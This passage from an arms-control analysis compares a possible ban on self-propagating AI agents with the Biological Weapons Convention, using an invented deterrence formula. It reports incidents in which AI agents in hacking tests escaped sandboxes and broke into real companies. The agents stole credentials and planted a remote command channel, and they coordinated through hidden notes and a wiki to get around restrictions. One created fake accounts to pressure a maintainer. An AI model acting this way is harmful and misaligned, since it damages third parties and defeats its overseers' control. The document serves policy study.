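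If they are right, the owner of such an agent should fear it more than any earlier worm. Fixing one's own computers in advance protects them from a program that always uses the same few flaws, but would protect them much less from an agent that looks for new ones. The owner could tell the agent to spare certain countries or to stop on a certain date, but would have to rely on it to follow those instructions. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite American government research in which AI agents exploited loopholes and got around the rules meant to constrain them. Better targeting could reduce this fear if engineers found a way to keep an agent reliably within the networks its owner chose.

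Dubber and Lazar call the development of self-propagating AI agents inevitable. They expect rivalry to outweigh fear and push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because a weapon that nobody can contain or recall is less useful to a government that has to live with the results. American officials reasoned similarly about biological weapons in 1969, but they had 25 years of testing to draw on. No government has comparable experience with self-propagating AI agents.

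## What the comparison predicts for an unverified ban on self-propagating AI agents

A government that signed a ban on self-propagating AI agents would still have to decide whether to obey it. With germ weapons, that decision depended on how useful the weapons were, how much they might harm the country that owned them, and what would happen if other countries discovered the violation. A short formula, devised for this report as an illustration, combines these considerations. All the numbers in it are invented.

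Suppose G is what a state gains from the weapon beyond what its other weapons already provide. B is the blowback it expects, p is the chance that others expose it, and L is the penalty it would then suffer. The state keeps the weapon in secret when

G > B + pL

The chance of exposure needed to deter the state is therefore (G − B) / L. If G is smaller than B, the state gives up the weapon even with no chance of exposure. If (G − B) / L is more than 100 percent, the state keeps the weapon even when exposure is certain.

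| Case | G | B | L | Chance of exposure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969 | 2 | 3 | 10 | None |
| Soviet Union, 1971 | 8 | 1 | 20 | 35 percent |
| AI worm that its owner trusts | 6 | 1 | 10 | 50 percent |
| AI worm that its owner half trusts | 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 percent |
| AI worm that its owner expects to lose control of | 6 | 7 | 10 | None |

The American gain is small because nuclear weapons could already do most of what germ weapons could do. Blowback covers accidents and germs drifting back over American or allied troops. With these numbers, the United States gives up the weapon even without any threat of exposure, which is roughly what happened. Even if B were only 1, a 10 percent chance of exposure would be enough to make it give up the weapon, and a government that faced a free press and congressional hearings could hardly have counted on a lower chance than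 that.

The Soviet generals hoped for much more from the weapons, and the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk did not put them off. Leaders who thought they had a 10 percent chance of exposure would have weighed a gain of 8 against a cost of 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 3, and gone ahead. Inspections might have changed their minds by raising the chance above 35 percent. But the penalty was mild. Western leaders complained in private, and their governments later paid the scientists to do peaceful work. If L is 5 rather than 20, the threshold is 140 percent, so even certain exposure could not have deterred the programme. This would explain why Gorbachev kept it going after two governments had told him they knew about it.

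For the AI worm, the decision depends mainly on the estimate of B. Suppose the real chance of exposure is 20 percent. A state that puts B at 1 keeps the worm, even if the penalty doubles to 20. A state that puts B at 5 gives it up. A change in G would matter just as much, but planners can estimate G better because they know what they already gain from ordinary hacking. Estimates of B vary widely. Stuxnet did little harm to the computers it reached by mistake, whereas Dubber and Lazar think an AI agent could resist containment in ways that no physical system can.

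A treaty without inspections would mainly raise L, because a government caught with the weapon would also have broken a promise. This would most affect states that barely want the weapon. If G exceeds B by 1, raising L from 2 to 10 cuts the chance of exposure needed to deter a state from 50 percent to 10 percent. The same change still leaves the required chance at 70 percent if G exceeds B by 7, down from an impossible 350 percent.

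*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements, including the Convention, and concludes that any agreement on AI would probably need effective verification. In the formula, inspections raise p, which matters only if G is larger than B. The conclusion is therefore right for a state like the Soviet Union, but not for one like the United States of 1969, which needed no inspectors. Nobody knows yet whether a state with an AI worm would be more like the Soviet Union or the United States.

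The formula treats a government as a single actor that calculates carefully, although Ovchinnikov probably wanted money for genetics and Soviet officials misled their own leaders. It also leaves out taboos, because people who find a weapon unthinkable don't calculate whether it is worth having. Finally, it treats possession and use alike. A stored worm harms its owner only if someone leaks it or a test goes wrong, so fear of blowback should restrain use more than possession. It should still restrain possession somewhat, because a secret weapon that is too dangerous to release is worth little.

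### Five predictions

The Convention's history suggests five predictions about an unverified ban on self-propagating AI agents. Each depends on a condition that held for biological weapons but may not hold for these agents.

Most states would probably be willing to sign if, as with the Convention, joining did not require them to admit inspectors. But the Convention also needed the leading powers, and the United States had renounced its biological weapons before the superpowers agreed on a text. No major cyber power seems to have renounced worms in the same way. The United States and China also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, which contains no commitments about states' own cyber weapons. Many small states might therefore sign while the few that could build the weapon did not.

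At least one capable state would probably keep a programme and call it something else. Biopreparat could pass as a drug enterprise because lawful and unlawful work used the same equipment. The overlap is even greater for code. AI companies already test how well their strongest models can hack by running them against test networks with the usual safeguards off. A weapons team would do much the same and could describe it as safety testing.

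Accusations would be hard to settle under a ban on code that had the same arrangements as the Convention. The Convention has no investigators and its parties decide by consensus, so the meetings on Cuba's and Russia's charges reached no conclusion. A treaty with inspectors can do better, as a case in Wasil and colleagues illustrates. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had a secret nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency then inspected the country and found it in violation of its obligations, and the Security Council eventually imposed sanctions. An opposition group might also reveal a secret cyber programme, but under an unverified ban nobody would be responsible for checking the claim.

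The first solid evidence of cheating would probably come from an insider, a leak or an accident, as it did with Pasechnik and at Sverdlovsk. The Iranian case suggests that this can happen even when there are inspectors. Code can escape by accident, as germs can. But building a worm takes far fewer people than the Soviet programme did, so there would be fewer potential defectors. A defector from a cyber unit could, however, bring the weapon itself on a portable drive, whereas Pasechnik could offer little more than his word.

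One exposed violation would not end the ban unless other states wanted the weapon. Britain and the United States did not rearm when they learned about the Soviet programme, because they had already decided they could do without germ weapons. Whether governments will feel the same about AI worms depends largely on B, which nobody has measured. Exposure could also spread the weapon, since an escaped agent might give other states a working copy, whereas the discovery of the Soviet anthrax plants did not give anthrax to anyone else.

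| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most states sign | A ban without inspections attracts more than 100 states, including the United States, China and Russia | The main cyber powers refuse, or insist on exempting agents that a government has authorised |
| A capable state cheats under cover | A defector or a leaked file reveals a self-propagating agent in a defensive unit or a company | A large leak of a party's hacking tools contains nothing that spreads by itself |
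| Accusations go unsettled | Two governments blame each other for an outbreak, and no body rules on it | The accused state's allies accept an independent technical finding |
| Insiders, leaks or accidents expose the cheating | The first proof is a witness, a stolen file or an escaped agent | The first proof comes from declarations, satellite images or counts of chips |
| The ban survives one violation | Other parties condemn the cheat and stay in the treaty | Other parties withdraw or start programmes of their own |

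Covert cheating is the hardest of these to rule out. A leak shows only what one unit had at one time, and Western governments did not know for decades how large the Soviet programme was.

### AI models that broke into real systems

There is already some evidence about accidents. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' systems while being tested on hacking. The models were commercial products or research prototypes, not state weapons, and nobody had told them to attack those organisations.

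OpenAI's case was the most serious. In July its agents were taking a hacking test in a closed environment. One of the few links to the outside was a server that supplied software packages, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found an unknown flaw in it and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold solutions to the test, so they broke in and by 13 July had run their own commands on 41 of its servers. They shared passwords and tools by leaving one another notes on the package server. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of the secrets were credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

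Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

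Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

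In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In July it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but after further analysis it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

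The Meta and Google cases came from the same faulty set-up at Irregular. Meta said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, adds that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

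Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also had an accident. In July it found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt did no real-world harm.

Anthropic said in July that Claude had not "exfiltrated" itself, or copied itself out of the test, and later added that each of its four incidents involved single instances working alone. The details that Meta and Google confirmed include break-ins but no copying. OpenAI's agents came closer to copying themselves. They installed a small control program on Hugging Face's servers, which checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, so the model could direct the servers without moving to them. If each captured server had also searched for new victims, this would have been the kind of self-propagating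 agent that stays in contact with a model running elsewhere.

These accidents suggest that a government should put B higher than it otherwise would. OpenAI relied on a sealed environment, but its agents broke out. The companies that used Irregular wrongly thought their models had no internet connection. A well-behaved run is not much reassurance either, because Anthropic's research model stopped of its own accord but usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run.

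However, a military agent with an accurate list of targets might be more reliable than these models, most of which had false information about where they were. When Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. A government could reasonably expect further improvement, which would lower B and make the weapon more attractive.

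### Voluntary disclosure and Soviet concealment

Some of the companies admitted what had happened within days, whereas Moscow took thirteen years to admit that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a military cause. OpenAI went public the day after it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and disclosed them on 30 July.

Google was slower, confirming its incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses the company of keeping quiet for months. Irregular says it notified the AI companies in late July, so if Google found out that way, it kept quiet for seven or eight weeks.

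On 4 September, outside researchers exposed another OpenAI case in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a little-used German wiki, mainly in June. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe that OpenAI found out in June and said nothing, because 33 internet addresses linked to the company visited the wiki on 26 June, and OpenAI's final report on the Hugging Face attack, two months later, did not explicitly mention it. This evidence is suggestive but does not show who at the company knew what. Twelve days after the researchers published, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

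The companies had less control over the evidence than the Soviet government did. The KGB could confiscate hospital records in Sverdlovsk, but OpenAI could not stop Hugging Face from announcing the break-in, which it did before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Irregular had worked for several of the companies, so one disclosure made the others more likely. Politicians also asked questions, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter telling Meta that its case raised "fundamental questions" about how it contained and monitored its models.

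The companies also had less to lose, since they were admitting to accidents in safety tests, whereas Soviet officials would have been admitting that their country had broken a treaty. Under a ban on self-propagating agents, a military laboratory that reported an escape would also be admitting to a violation. A heavy penalty that deters cheating also discourages a state that has already cheated from admitting it. The companies' openness in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how a government would behave if a banned agent escaped.

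Even an honest owner may not know what its agents have done. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while collecting records for an outside investigator, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A government could mistakenly declare, in good faith, that none of its agents had escaped.

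### Tracing an escaped agent to its owner

In the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, the victims' locations pointed to a fixed source, a military compound. The locations of an escaped AI agent's victims would not show where it came from, because even the first victim could be on another continent.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how an investigation might go. Hugging Face realised that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July only as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that OpenAI's agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its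 investigation. It might have identified the source from that clue alone, but OpenAI's cooperation made this much easier. A military unit would have tried to hide its server's name and would not have contacted the victim, so its attack would have been harder to trace.

An agent's design affects how easy it is to trace. If the agent depends on a model running on its owner's servers, it has to communicate with them, and investigators may be able to follow the connection. An agent that carries its own model can avoid that communication, but it leaves the model behind for investigators to study. They might recognise whose model it was without learning who sent the agent. The hackers in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 apparently worked for China but used an American model. Investigators who capture an agent could therefore suspect the wrong country.

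The code itself has also provided limited evidence. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had probably used AI to write an attack on an unknown software flaw. According to Heise's *Google*, the company had no direct proof and relied on signs such as textbook-style formatting and an invented severity score. Quartz (2026) reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, called it "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene". But these signs indicated only that a language model had helped write the code, and many people have access to one.

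Csernatoni and Pawlak expect AI agents to make attribution harder because thousands of them can act for one person, often with no sign of who that person is. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts. Agents can also produce false clues, by design or by mistake.

Governments eventually identified who was behind WannaCry and NotPetya, so attribution is far from hopeless. A disease outbreak may be natural, but a worm is usually an obvious attack, and the doubt is about who launched it. In the formula, the chance of exposure for an escaped worm is the chance that someone notices it multiplied by the chance that they convincingly identify its owner. If these are 90 percent and 40 percent, again invented numbers, the chance of exposure is 36 percent. That would deter the state that half trusts its worm,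 but not the one that trusts it.

### More actors and free copies

Only two states ever learned to spread biological agents on a large scale. Far more governments and groups could use AI agents for hacking, and many have begun to use AI for parts of the work. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect that states with few skilled hackers will be able to compensate with AI agents, and that criminals will face lower barriers over time.

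Fully autonomous attacks by hostile groups still seem to be rare. SiliconANGLE reports that Google's analysts had not seen a complete autonomous attack system used against real targets. A group with suspected links to China had tried to build one that would carry out the early stages of a break-in by itself, but Google shut down the group's accounts and other resources before it got any further. For now, the difficulty of building a self-propagating agent probably limits how many states and groups could break a ban. That limit may not last, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

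Criminals do not sign treaties, so a ban would affect them only through the police and courts of the countries that joined. States could still benefit from giving up the weapon, because keeping a worm does not protect a country from someone else's. But governments would need to study criminal worms to defend against them, which would give any state with a secret weapons programme another excuse for it.

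Companies develop the most capable AI models, and governments are often their customers. Private companies had no comparable role in the history of germ weapons, since Biopreparat looked like an enterprise but belonged to the Soviet state. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites companies' lead in AI as a major difference from nuclear weapons, where governments led the work. A treaty would therefore have to bind companies through national law, as the Convention does by requiring its parties to enforce the ban at home.

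Governments have a lot of power over these companies. Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in July 2026 that an American export order had required Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models, which in effect disabled them for everyone. The government can also press companies to supply technology to its armed forces. In February the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude. Anthropic refused to allow autonomous lethal targeting or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI won a military contract within hours. A state that wanted a secret AI weapon might not need its own Biopreparat if it could buy most of the technology.

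Relying on companies would also create more potential witnesses. Soviet weapons scientists lived in closed cities under KGB surveillance, but an American engineer can resign and call a journalist. The Information learned about Meta's case from people familiar with it. This safeguard would be much weaker in a country where the government controls the press, and it would not help if a military unit adapted a purchased model without telling the company.

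Because AI agents are easy to copy, a state would also struggle to prove that it had disarmed. When the United States destroyed its biological weapons, journalists could watch, and the anthrax and filled munitions were gone. The country could have grown more, but that would have taken a laboratory, equipment and time. A government that deleted an AI agent in front of witnesses would prove very little, because it could have kept a copy on a drive in a safe. Even a state that had complied with a duty to destroy its existing agents, like the duty in Article II of the Convention, would find it almost impossible to demonstrate that it had done so.
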